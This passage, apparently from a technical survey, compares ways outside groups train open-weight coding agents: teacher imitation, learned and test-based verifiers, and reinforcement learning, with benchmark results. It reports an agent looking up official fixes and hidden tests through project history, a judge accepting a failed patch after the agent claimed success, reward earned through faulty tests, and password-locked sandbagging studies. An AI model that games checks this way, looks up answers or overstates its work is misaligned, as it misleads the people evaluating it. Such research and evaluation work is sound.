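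The lead over SWE-Gym may be due more to the teacher model than to the tasks. About 86% of the successful runs that Yang and colleagues collected for this comparison came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest from GPT-4o. In SWE-Gym, 86% came from GPT-4o and the rest from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The teacher's written reasoning matters as well as its commands. When Jain and colleagues removed the reasoning and trained on the commands alone, the score fell from 34.4% to 30.4%. Shen and colleagues found a far larger effect in a similar experiment in 2026. They trained Qwen 3-32B, a newer student, on 4,200 runs from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model that writes long chains of reasoning. The student scored 41.0% with the reasoning included and 23.0% without it. The lower score is slightly below the 24.4% they list for the model before fine-tuning, so training on the commands alone apparently has little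 benefit.

### Choosing among several attempts

A developer can also use the recorded runs to train a verifier. Failed runs become useful here, because the verifier needs examples of failure.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a second copy of the 32-billion-parameter model to read a complete run and answer whether it had solved the task. They trained it on 1,318 successful runs and as many failed ones, taken partly from the teachers and partly from the fine-tuned student. The verifier's score for a run is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

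$$r = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.10, then $r = 0.75$. The system submits the patch from the run with the highest $r$.

A single attempt succeeded on 20.6% of tasks. With 16 attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 42.8% (pass@16), and the attempt chosen by the verifier succeeded on 32.0% (best@16), so the verifier achieved about half the improvement that perfect selection would have given. Verifiers trained only on runs by GPT-4o and Claude stalled at around 22%, presumably because the fine-tuned model makes different mistakes from those models.

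Jain and colleagues compared this kind of learned judge with a verifier that runs tests. To write the tests, they trained a separate 32-billion-parameter agent on 2,203 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tests for an issue. The agent writes a script with ten tests, and each candidate patch gets a point for every test it passes. A patch gets zero if it breaks more of the project's existing tests than the candidate that breaks the fewest.

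With 26 attempts per task, the generated tests reached 43.7% and the learned judge 42.8%, and by then both had levelled off. They fail for different reasons:

- The generated tests often cannot separate a good patch from a bad one. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the best correct patch and the best incorrect one. Some tests fail even the official fix because they contain bugs themselves.
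- The judge partly relies on what the agent wrote about its own work. Its best@26 fell to 37.6% when it saw only the patch. In one failed run on the SymPy library, the judge gave most attention to passages in which the agent announced that its fix worked, and it accepted the patch.

The hybrid verifier first uses the judge to draw up a shortlist and then ranks the shortlist mainly by tests. For candidate $k$, let $t_k$ be its points from the tests and $j_k$ the judge's probability:

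$$s_k = \begin{cases} t_k + j_k & \text{if } j_k \text{ is among the } n \text{ highest} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose patch A passes seven tests and gets 0.62 from the judge, patch B passes seven and gets 0.81, and patch C passes nine and gets 0.08. With a shortlist of two, C drops out despite passing the most tests, and B beats A by 7.81 to 7.62. Since $j_k$ is never more than 1, it mainly breaks ties.

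The hybrid verifier reached 51.0% with 26 attempts, while pass@26 was 64.4%. It captured about 55% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, similar to the share Pan and colleagues achieved with 16 attempts. It scored 49.8% without the shortlist, and it scored 47.4% when it used only the project's existing tests instead of the generated ones.

The prompt for the test-writing agent includes a starter script for Django, which suits this benchmark in particular because Django accounts for 231 of its 500 tasks. Jain and colleagues say such an example improves test generation for about 2% of problems.

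R2E-Gym's 51.0% is not comparable with SWE-smith's 40.2%, as Yang and colleagues point out. The R2E-Gym system makes 26 attempts at each issue, writes tests and uses two more trained models to select a patch. The SWE-smith model makes one attempt and submits it. The score to compare with SWE-smith's is R2E-Gym's single-attempt 34.4%. SWE-smith has no best@26 score because its developers did not train a verifier. An assessor who allows 26 attempts and trained verifiers can treat 51.0% as reachable, but must then allow every other model the same.

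### Training data without tests

*SERA*, from the Allen Institute for AI, does away with both the planted bugs and the tests. Shen and colleagues produced their training data in four steps:

1. They pick a function at random and tell the teacher that it has a certain type of bug, drawn from a list of 51. Nobody has checked that the bug exists. The teacher looks around and makes some change, which is often a tidier version of the code or better documentation instead of a repair.
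2. The teacher writes a description of that change in the style of a pull request.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code, with only the description, and tries to make the same change.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

If $P_1$ is the set of changed lines in the original patch and $P_2$ the set in the second, the comparison gives

$$r = \frac{|P_1 \cap P_2|}{|P_1|}$$

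If the original patch changes eight lines and the second patch contains six of them, $r$ is 0.75. The team calls this comparison soft verification, and the developer can choose how high $r$ must be. The method works on any repository, including private code without tests.

The choice of threshold made little difference. Shen and colleagues trained models on up to 7,400 runs, with thresholds from 0, which accepts every run, to 1, which requires every line to match. The models' scores differed by at most 2.9 points, and a statistical test found no significant difference ($p = 0.066$). With only three scores per threshold, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The results are decent evidence that strict checking has no large benefit at this scale, but only weak evidence that it has no benefit at all.

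Yang and colleagues had found the opposite in SWE-smith, where training on successful runs beat training on a random mixture of successes and failures. The quality of the failed runs may explain the difference. Nearly two thirds of the attempts on SWE-smith tasks failed, and some of those runs ended only because the teacher reached its 75-step limit. In SERA, the teacher rarely reached its limit when making the original change, so even a run that misses the target is usually complete and orderly.

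Shen and colleagues also propose line overlap as a substitute for tests that takes less compute. Across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, overlap correlated very strongly with the share of issues solved. Each evaluation averages over hundreds of tasks, so the correlation supports using overlap to rank models, but it does not establish that overlap can be used to tell a correct patch from an incorrect one in a single run.

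The final model, SERA-32B, is Qwen 3-32B trained on about 25,000 runs from the open-weight model GLM-4.6. It scored 49.5% with a context of 32,000 tokens and, without further training, 54.2% with 64,000 tokens. The $2,000 budget mentioned earlier is enough to train a model that beats those from previous projects with public code and data. The team estimates that it would cost $9,000 to match Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral that scored 50.0% at the shorter context.

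Shen and colleagues report that SERA matches the performance of SWE-smith at one fifty-seventh of the cost, and that of SkyRL, a reinforcement-learning project, at one twenty-sixth. These ratios come from curves fitted to scores at different budgets, and they reflect both cheaper runs and a higher estimated value per run. SERA's advantage is smaller when the data are compared directly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher and 4,776 runs from each method, Qwen 3-32B scored 30.0% after training on SERA data and 25.3% after training on SWE-smith data. Much of SERA's advantage therefore comes from using a teacher that is cheap to run and shows its full reasoning.

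Fine-tuning on SWE-smith data raised Qwen 3-32B's score only from 24.4% to 25.3%, although the same data had added tens of points to the previous generation of Qwen. Shen and colleagues suspect that the SWE-smith method was unintentionally tuned to the older model, and they warn that their own method might not transfer beyond the Qwen and GLM families.

Their repeated tests also show how much scores vary by chance. Across 78 experimental conditions, the standard deviation between seeds (repeats with different random numbers) ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. They estimate that detecting a true one-point difference takes about 15 seeds, but many papers report results from only one seed.

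### Reading first, running later

Ludwig and colleagues at Nvidia used real issues but did most of the training without needing a working environment. They first trained the student on SWE-ZERO, a set of runs in which the teacher could search and edit files but not execute the project's code. They then trained it on SWE-HERO, a much smaller set of ordinary runs in containers.

SWE-ZERO took tasks from existing collections of GitHub pull requests and used the same generic sandbox for all of them. The teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, is an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters. It read the issue, looked for the cause, edited the code and reviewed its work without testing anything. These runs use 40% fewer tokens than ordinary ones, and they can be collected from old projects that nobody has managed to install.

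The teacher tried to execute code in 35% of runs despite the restriction, and a program discarded those runs. Other rules removed runs in which the teacher changed nothing, edited the test files, exceeded the step limit or repeatedly misused the editor. About 600,000 of more than a million runs remained. The team kept two for each of 150,000 tasks and never used tests to check these 300,000 runs.

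The SWE-HERO set has about 13,000 runs, one per task, from environments that SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and similar projects had already built. Tests were available this time, but because the set was small, Ludwig and colleagues kept the runs that failed. Neither stage therefore includes the rejection step the original method is named for.

The student was again Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, the family that the founding projects had used. After both stages, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 62.2% of SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three evaluations. It solved 57.7% when it was not allowed to execute code in the test either. For the smaller versions, the first stage accounts for most of the final score:

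| Student | After SWE-ZERO | After SWE-HERO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 46.8% | 52.7% |
| 14B | 54.5% | 60.8% |

A 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than any of the original projects' 32-billion-parameter models did in a single attempt. The team also extended the context window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, so the training data does not explain the whole difference.

The skills carried over to other programming languages, although all the training data was in Python. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 44.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine other languages. Yang and colleagues created that benchmark, and their own model had improved on it only from 6.5% to 8.4%. It sometimes wrote Python-like code in files that were clearly in another language.

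SWE-HERO saves money on containers and manual setup, but its first stage needs over a million runs by a very large model. SERA-32B was trained on about 25,000 runs, so a group with little computing power could more easily repeat SERA. However, anyone can skip the most expensive part of SWE-HERO by starting from its published runs.

SERA and SWE-HERO also removed the dependence on closed models by using teachers with public weights, which no company can withdraw. The first projects bought the agent runs they trained on from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could in principle refuse to sell them.

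### How close a student comes to its teacher

Recent students have come closer to their teachers than the SWE-smith model did. The scores in each row come from the same scaffold:

| Student | Teacher | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith, 32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| SERA, 32B | GLM-4.5-Air | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| SERA, 32B | GLM-4.6 | 49.5% | 60.8% |
| SWE-HERO, 32B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 62.2% | 69.6% |

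A student model can match its teacher within a narrow area. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen 3-32B on 8,000 runs from the Django codebase alone, for about $1,300. It solved 52.2% of the benchmark's Django issues, compared with 51.2% for its teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, with overlapping margins of error. The same approach fell short on Sphinx, a documentation tool, where the student scored 37.1% and the teacher 43.5%.

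The Django result also has a possible source of leakage. The training runs contained no benchmark issues, but they used snapshots of the code from across the period the benchmark covers. The later snapshots would normally include the developers' fixes for earlier benchmark issues.

Shen and colleagues think the teacher's ability roughly limits what this kind of training can achieve, with only modest exceptions. They suggest that a developer who already has the strongest available model, and so has no better teacher to imitate, might need reinforcement learning to make further progress.

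## Reinforcement learning by outside developers

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The developer needs training environments and a lot of computing power, but doesn't need a stronger model for the trained model to imitate. In mid-2025, outside groups began to report large gains from RL on repository tasks that take dozens of steps.

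### How the training works

Most of these groups use some version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the training set.
2. Let the current model attempt each task several times, usually 8 or 10, with a separate container for each attempt.
3. Run the tests on every final patch and turn the result into a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.
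4. Compare each attempt with the other attempts at the same task.
5. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in better-than-average attempts become more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less probable.

The next round starts from the updated model. The comparison gives each attempt a number called its advantage. If attempt $i$ earned reward $R_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma_R$, then

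$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58.

The training program then limits how far one update can go. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when it made the attempt. The program maximises the average of

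$$\min\left(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

where "clip" means that values outside the range count as the nearest limit. With limits of 0.8 and 1.3, a token in a successful attempt that had a probability of 0.40 gets no further push once it reaches 0.52. In a failed attempt, the push stops at 0.32. As in supervised fine-tuning, the program masks the tool output.

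RL uses failed attempts, which rejection-sampling fine-tuning throws away, and it always trains on the current model's own mistakes. But every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training on a failed attempt makes a useful search less likely along with the bad edit that followed it.

### When a whole group fails

If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. With pass/fail rewards, a task that the model solves with probability $q$ produces such a silent group of $G$ attempts with probability

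$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) points out that when a model attempts a task eight times with a 10% success rate, the chance that all eight attempts get the same result and give no training signal is $0.1^8 + 0.9^8$, or 43%. The chance rises to 66% at a 5% success rate and 92% at 1%. Very easy tasks have the same problem, while a task the model solves half the time has less than a 1% chance of giving no signal. Pass/fail RL therefore depends on tasks that the model already sometimes solves.

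Mehta and colleagues restored the signal with partial credit. Their reward is the share of the requested checks that an attempt satisfies, and it drops to zero if the attempt breaks any existing test:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{no existing test fails}] \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j$$

Here $F_j$ is the score on check $j$, from 0 to 1. The table shows an invented group of eight attempts at a task with 12 checks, none of which succeeds completely:

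| Attempts | Checks passed | Existing tests | Pass/fail reward | Partial-credit reward | Advantage with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 of 12 | intact | 0 | 0.75 | +1.29 |
| 3 | 6 of 12 | intact | 0 | 0.50 | +0.26 |
| 2 | 3 of 12 | intact | 0 | 0.25 | −0.77 |
| 1 | 11 of 12 | one broken | 0 | 0 | −1.81 |

Pass/fail rewards would give no training signal for this group. With partial credit, training reinforces most strongly the two attempts that came closest without breaking anything. The attempt with 11 checks ranks last because the rule about existing tests stops the model from gaining reward by breaking old features to add new ones.

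Partial credit only helps on tasks whose tests check several requirements separately. If a task has only one fail-to-pass test, the share passed is always 0 or 1, so the reward is the same as under all-or-nothing scoring.

In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further and score individual steps. After every edit, a second container replays the change and runs the tests while the agent keeps working. The code's value is the share of target tests fixed, minus 0.1 if any existing test is broken, minus half the share of existing tests broken. Each step gets credit in proportion to the change in this value. If an edit fixes two of four target tests and breaks one of 100 existing tests, the value rises by 0.395. Repairing the broken test adds another 0.105, for a total of 0.5, the same as if the agent had broken nothing. The agent also gets credit the first time it finds or opens a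 relevant file.

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a language model to grade the steps against a rubric. But they first train their student model to imitate runs by Claude and the open-weight model MiniMax 2.5, so its final ability does not come from RL alone.

### Two agents trained without a teacher

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose open-weight model that solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. The model's main problem was the command format. In some turns it described an edit without writing it as a command the scaffold could read, and in others it issued several commands at once.

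The team, mostly from the company Nebius AI, first fixed these habits by fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs. They had the model attempt each of 7,249 tasks from SWE-rebench 10 times and kept the 6,548 runs that passed. They masked the turns that had caused format errors, so the model learned only from its valid commands. Then they ran RL in two stages with 10 attempts per task, updating all the weights on 128 Nvidia H200 graphics processors. For the second stage, they doubled the context window to 131,000 tokens and the step limit to 80, and dropped tasks that the model had never solved or had solved too often.

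| | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | SWE-rebench May, pass@1 | SWE-rebench June, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After fine-tuning on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first RL stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second RL stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The 15.2-point rise in the first RL stage is the easiest result to interpret because the context window stayed the same. The final model had twice as much context during the test, which may explain some of the last 3.3 points. Scores also roughly doubled in the SWE-rebench columns, which use tasks that the team kept out of the training set, but the second stage brought no clear gain there.

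The reward included a penalty for attempts longer than 10 steps. In the first stage, which permitted 40 steps, an attempt that took 25 lost half a point. With this penalty, ten failed attempts of different lengths no longer receive the same reward, but training favours the shortest one.

In July 2025, Agentica, a research project at Berkeley, and the cloud company Together AI released an agent called DeepSWE-Preview. It is unrelated to Datacurve's 2026 DeepSWE benchmark, which appears below. According to Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), the developers applied RL directly to Qwen3-32B, with no imitation stage. They used 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, eight attempts per task and a pass/fail reward. Training took six days on 64 H100 processors, or 9,216 processor hours. At an assumed $2.50 per processor hour, this would cost about $23,000, excluding the machines that ran the containers.

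The single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. The developers' headline figure of 59% is a best@16 score, for which a hybrid verifier of the R2E-Gym type chose among 16 attempts. Jain and colleagues trained that verifier's test-writing component on runs by Claude, so a teacher model may have contributed to the 59%, though not to the 42.2%. Agentica's model card, *DeepSWE-Preview*, recommends running the model with R2E-Gym's prompts and tools.

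The developers also removed the division by $\sigma_R$ from the advantage formula. That division gives extra weight to tasks the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With the division, a success has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one in eight attempts and 1 if half the attempts succeed. Without it, the advantages are 0.88 and 0.5.

The two teams disagree about whether to train on attempts that run out of time, steps or context. Together AI excludes them because an agent may stumble on a correct patch and then keep editing files at random, and a reward would reinforce the whole sequence. In a test with a 14-billion-parameter model, excluding them prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward. Golubev and colleagues found that many of these attempts were stuck in a loop, and that discarding them removes the examples that would teach the model not to loop. Both effects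 are plausible and could occur in the same training run.

DeepSWE-Preview's developers also reported several failures. RL on SWE-smith and SWE-Gym tasks brought little improvement, often because every attempt in a group failed. They trained four versions of Qwen3-32B on runs by Claude and then applied RL, but none improved during 100 rounds of RL.

In 2025, the developers could claim that RL alone had beaten most earlier agents trained by imitation, but imitation has since moved ahead. Training the same base model by imitation, Shen and colleagues reached 54.2% for about $2,000, and Together AI later reached 59.4% with *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a large set of recorded agent runs. For a model that starts with a low score and has much stronger models to copy, imitation has so far achieved more for less money. RL should matter more, as Shen and colleagues suggested, when the base model is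 already among the strongest available.

### A model already trained as a coding agent

Kimi K2.7 Code is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them for each token, and solves 60% of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. In October 2026, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI reported that a short period of reinforcement learning had raised its score on all six benchmarks they tried.

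Surge AI sells expert-made training data, and the 1,700 tasks came from its own collections. In 1,000 of them, the agent must change a real repository to meet a specification, which lists requirements that separate tests can check, including what must stay the same. In the other 700, the agent must produce a result in a command-line environment, such as a working program, and hidden checks examine the final state.

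The model went through the tasks about once, with eight attempts at each, for a total of roughly 13,800 attempts. The team gave partial credit and trained only a LoRA adapter of rank 32, on 64 H200 processors. They replaced the ratio $\rho$ for each token with one ratio for the whole attempt, the geometric mean of the token ratios, because token ratios fluctuate too much in a model that sends different tokens through different groups of weights.

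The $p$ values below give the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had made no difference:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Before | After | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Issues that need changes to several files | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | New features in existing projects | 113 | 31.0% (public score) | 43.4% | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 89 | 67.4% (public score) | 82.0% | 0.028 |
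| Terminal-Bench 3 | Longer and harder command-line tasks | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, with up to 10 hours per task | 20 | 5.0% (1 task) | 25.0% (5 tasks) | 0.089 |

Only the three Terminal-Bench gains are individually significant at the 0.05 level, and two of those benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, share most of their tasks. A standard correction for six comparisons would require $p$ below about 0.008, and none of the six gains meets that threshold. The evidence is stronger when the results are pooled. Counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 once, the average gain is 7.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 11.0 and $p < 0.001$. The pooled gain is also significant ($p = 0.004$) on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 and SWE-Marathon, which came out after the team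 had collected its training tasks.

Each score for the trained model comes from a single evaluation of a single training run. The starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are public figures that other organisations measured. The team also ran the original model on DeepSWE and got 26.5%, compared with the public figure of 31.0%. The gain over the team's own figure is 16.9 points, which is statistically significant ($p = 0.008$). The team never ran the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so its own set-up might not have reproduced the public figure of 67.4%, and the 14.6-point gain could be too high or too low. The trained model's score on Terminal-Bench 3 excludes eight runs that failed for technical reasons. Counting them as failures would lower the score to 10.8%.

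Surge AI has a commercial interest in the finding that a small set of expert tasks improves a leading model. To reduce bias, the team decided in advance to report the final version of the model, tuned no settings on the benchmarks, and checked that no training task overlapped with them. But it did not run comparisons that trained the model on 1,700 ordinary GitHub tasks, or on its own tasks with a pass/fail reward. The results therefore support the claim that this training helped, but they do not show whether the expert-written tasks or partial credit caused the improvement.

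The gains also carried over to other scaffolds. Training used a minimal loop with only a command line, while the Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon tests used two scaffolds that were not used in training. Shen and colleagues had found that models trained by imitation lose ability when the scaffold's conventions change slightly. On DeepSWE, the trained model needed a median of 98 steps instead of 150. On many of the tasks it newly solved, the original model had already built most of the solution.

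Very little of the model had to change, which matters in practice to an assessor. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research in which LoRA matched full-parameter training for RL, provided the adapter covered all the weight matrices. The earlier researchers' explanation is that each attempt provides very little information to store in the weights. If that holds for models of this size, restricting a developer to an adapter gives little protection against this kind of training.

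### Smaller models and unstable training

Also in October 2026, *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported gains on two recent small models from the Qwen3.5 family. The team, from the data company Snowflake and three American universities, used a single machine with eight Nvidia B200 processors. It used no teacher runs, although a larger Qwen model helped select and correct the tasks.

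| | 4B model, before and after | 9B model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (483 tasks) | 47.4% → 65.0% | 56.2% → 65.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, version 1 | 25.0% → 38.3% | 31.9% → 39.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, version 2 | 37.9% → 59.7% | 48.8% → 70.2% |

Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model already scored above the 40.2% that the 32-billion-parameter SWE-smith agent reached in 2025. The results are therefore a useful test of whether RL still helps models that start with good scores, although they cannot confirm the result for the much larger Kimi model. The stronger of the two models gained less on the first two benchmarks and about the same on the third, so there is no consistent sign that the gains disappear as the starting score rises.

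Each score averages four attempts per task, but most of the team's experiments used one training run each. The team also used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of each model to report, which makes those scores somewhat optimistic, but the SWE-Bench Pro scores do not have this problem. Liu and colleagues retested FrogNano, another group's agent built from the same 4-billion-parameter model, and got 60.4% on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 61.5% its developers reported.

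Much of their work went into finding out why RL on long tasks breaks down. They took 160 tasks that the model could already solve at least once in four attempts and trained on them over and over. A sound method should eventually master all of them. Two public training programs reached a reward of about 70% and then became unstable. The causes included these:

- The scaffold corrected badly written commands and let the attempt continue. If it then succeeded, the model received a reward for the bad command as well.
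- The software that ran the model and the software that trained it rounded numbers differently, so they disagreed about how probable each token was.
- After an update, the program went on using stored calculations from the old weights.

With these and other faults fixed, the reward reached 95.8%. Golubev and colleagues had run into a related problem in 2025, when a software upgrade began to filter out improbable tokens during the attempts. Scores rose at first, then fell after 5 to 10 rounds, and recovered once the team removed the filter. If an RL experiment brings no improvement, it therefore tells an assessor little about the model until the assessor has ruled out these faults.

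Faulty tests caused further losses. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 tasks from three public collections, all of which had passed the usual check of running the tests before and after the human fix. In 5,351 of them, a plausible but wrong patch could still earn the full reward. The team tightened the tests for most of these tasks, then trained one model with the old tests and another with the new ones. After 200 updates, the model trained with the new tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the old tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 updates, although it appeared to master more of its training tasks.

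An agent can also score points by looking up the answer. In 19 of 60 trials on SWE-Bench Pro, a larger Qwen model looked up the official fix or the hidden tests, mostly through the project's stored history. It solved 65% of the tasks with that access and 50% after the team deleted the later history and blocked the network. The Arctic-SWE scores come from the restricted setting, so comparing them with scores from unrestricted settings understates them.

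More training did not always help. The 4-billion-parameter model reached its best score on SWE-bench Verified after 250 updates and lost 8.6 points over the next 200 updates. The training program had retired tasks that the model solved every time, and by update 500 the model's average reward on a sample of those tasks had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85. The reward recorded during training barely moved, because the program counted every retired task as solved. The 9-billion-parameter model, trained on the same tasks with the same settings, showed no clear forgetting.

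## Whether the gains are elicited or taught

When training raises an agent's score, the released model may already have had the ability and failed to use it, or it may have acquired the ability from the training data. Most training probably does some of each. A gain is closer to elicitation the better it does on these tests:

- Reach: before training, the model already solves the task in at least some of many attempts.
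- Data: a small amount of training data is enough.
- Teacher: no stronger model supplied the skill.

The reach test depends on what counts as "many". Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct answer. The test is therefore only useful with a practical number of attempts, such as a few hundred. Too few attempts can make a task seem out of reach when it isn't, since a model that solves a task 30% of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing eight times in a row.

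Faulty tests also make it harder to tell whether a model already had an ability before fine-tuning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited the tests in SWE-Gym. They counted a test as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that they had run and that a language model judged a reasonable reading of the issue. In a sample of 512 tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model failed 77 in all eight attempts, and 74% of those had a faulty test, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. When the team added the missing requirement to the issue text, the model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 in eight attempts, and one added sentence took a task from zero successes to seven. Repeated failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. But about a quarter of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong, so a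 high score over many attempts can also overstate what a model can do.

### What fine-tuning recovers from a model with a hidden ability

Researchers can check such tests on models whose ability they know because they hid it themselves. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming, they locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model so that it imitated the 1-billion-parameter Pythia-1B. They then tried to restore its performance without using the password.

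On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When the team had locked a model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one subject restored performance in the other, even if each had its own password. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, raised the locked model above Llama's own level but left it well short of its real ability, however many answers the team used.

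The team also tried rewarding correct answers without giving demonstrations. This recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so closely that it hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

These results support the data test, since an ability that is already present can return after very little training. The other tests can be wrong. The programming demonstrations came from GPT-4, a far stronger model than the student, but the student already had the ability. Training on a stronger model's demonstrations may therefore only elicit what a model can already do. The locked mathematics model would have failed the reach test at any ordinary number of attempts, although it could solve the problems when given the password.

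Ability is probably harder to recover in real cases. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained most of their models to do well at the tasks before locking them, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, small models that had learned the lock from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to regain the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals that emerged in training. Nobody knows the true ability of the models that outside groups have turned into coding agents, so the evidence about them is indirect.

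### Unused ability in the SWE-Gym model

The clearest sign that SWE-Gym's 32-billion-parameter model had unused ability is how much its score changed with the scaffold. Pan and colleagues tested it before fine-tuning on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. It solved 3.0% in OpenHands, where the model has to plan its own steps, and 19.0% in Moatless Tools, which restricts it to a fixed workflow. Even after fine-tuning, it solved only 15.3% in OpenHands, less than it had solved in Moatless Tools before fine-tuning.

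However, Moatless supplies much of the plan. The comparison suggests that the model could repair many of the bugs when guided through the work, but not that it could organise a long run by itself. Fine-tuning in OpenHands may have taught it to do the latter.

Some of the untrained model's failures were simple malfunctions. In 29.4% of its OpenHands runs on SWE-bench Verified, it got stuck in a loop, repeating the same action three times in a row. Fine-tuning reduced this to 23.8%. Even if every run in that 5.6-point drop had become a success, the drop would explain less than half of the 13.6-point gain. On SWE-bench Lite, the model looped slightly more often after training, even though its score rose fivefold. Looping could explain more of the gain for the 7-billion-parameter version, whose looping rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 39.6% to 21.0%.

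### What the teachers supplied

According to a comparison by Golubev and colleagues, other early agents besides SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith relied on stronger teacher models. One of them was Skywork-SWE-32B, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.4% to 38.0%.

If the gains depended on the teacher, removing it should make them disappear. Pan and colleagues partly tested this. Their fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model attempted every SWE-Gym task six times and produced 868 successful runs. The team added these to the 491 teacher runs and trained the original model on the mixture. It scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, compared with 15.3% when trained on the teacher runs alone. This is evidence that the model's own runs were poor training material, but it is not a clean test of learning without a teacher, because the mixture still contained the teacher runs and the model that produced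 the other 868 had learned from them.

A second experiment, in Moatless, used no teacher. The untrained model made 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks, learned from its successes, and repeated the process. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 7.0% to 10.0%. The 32-billion-parameter model went from 19.0% to 19.7%, a gain of two tasks. Training reduced the share of the larger model's runs that ended without any change to the code from 24.3% to 9.7%, but almost all the extra patches were wrong. Pan and colleagues blame the restrictive scaffold and the simple training method.

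Later results support that explanation, since DeepSWE-Preview and the agent from Golubev and colleagues both made large gains without a teacher. The SWE-Gym result is therefore better evidence about an early method than about self-training in general.

It is also unclear what a student learns from its teacher. Shen and colleagues found that strictly checking patches made little difference, and they conclude that a run is valuable more for the skills it demonstrates, such as interpreting an instruction and navigating a codebase, than for a correct final patch. These skills could be new to the student, or the student could already have them and need only a few good demonstrations to recover them, as a password-locked model does. The amount of data helps to separate these explanations. The gains from SWE-Gym's 491 runs are compatible with elicitation. Ludwig and colleagues used about 300,000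 runs in their first stage alone, and their students came much closer to the teacher. A gain that keeps growing over that much data looks more like teaching, although nobody has measured how often those students could solve the same tasks before training.

### Near-misses in the Kimi study

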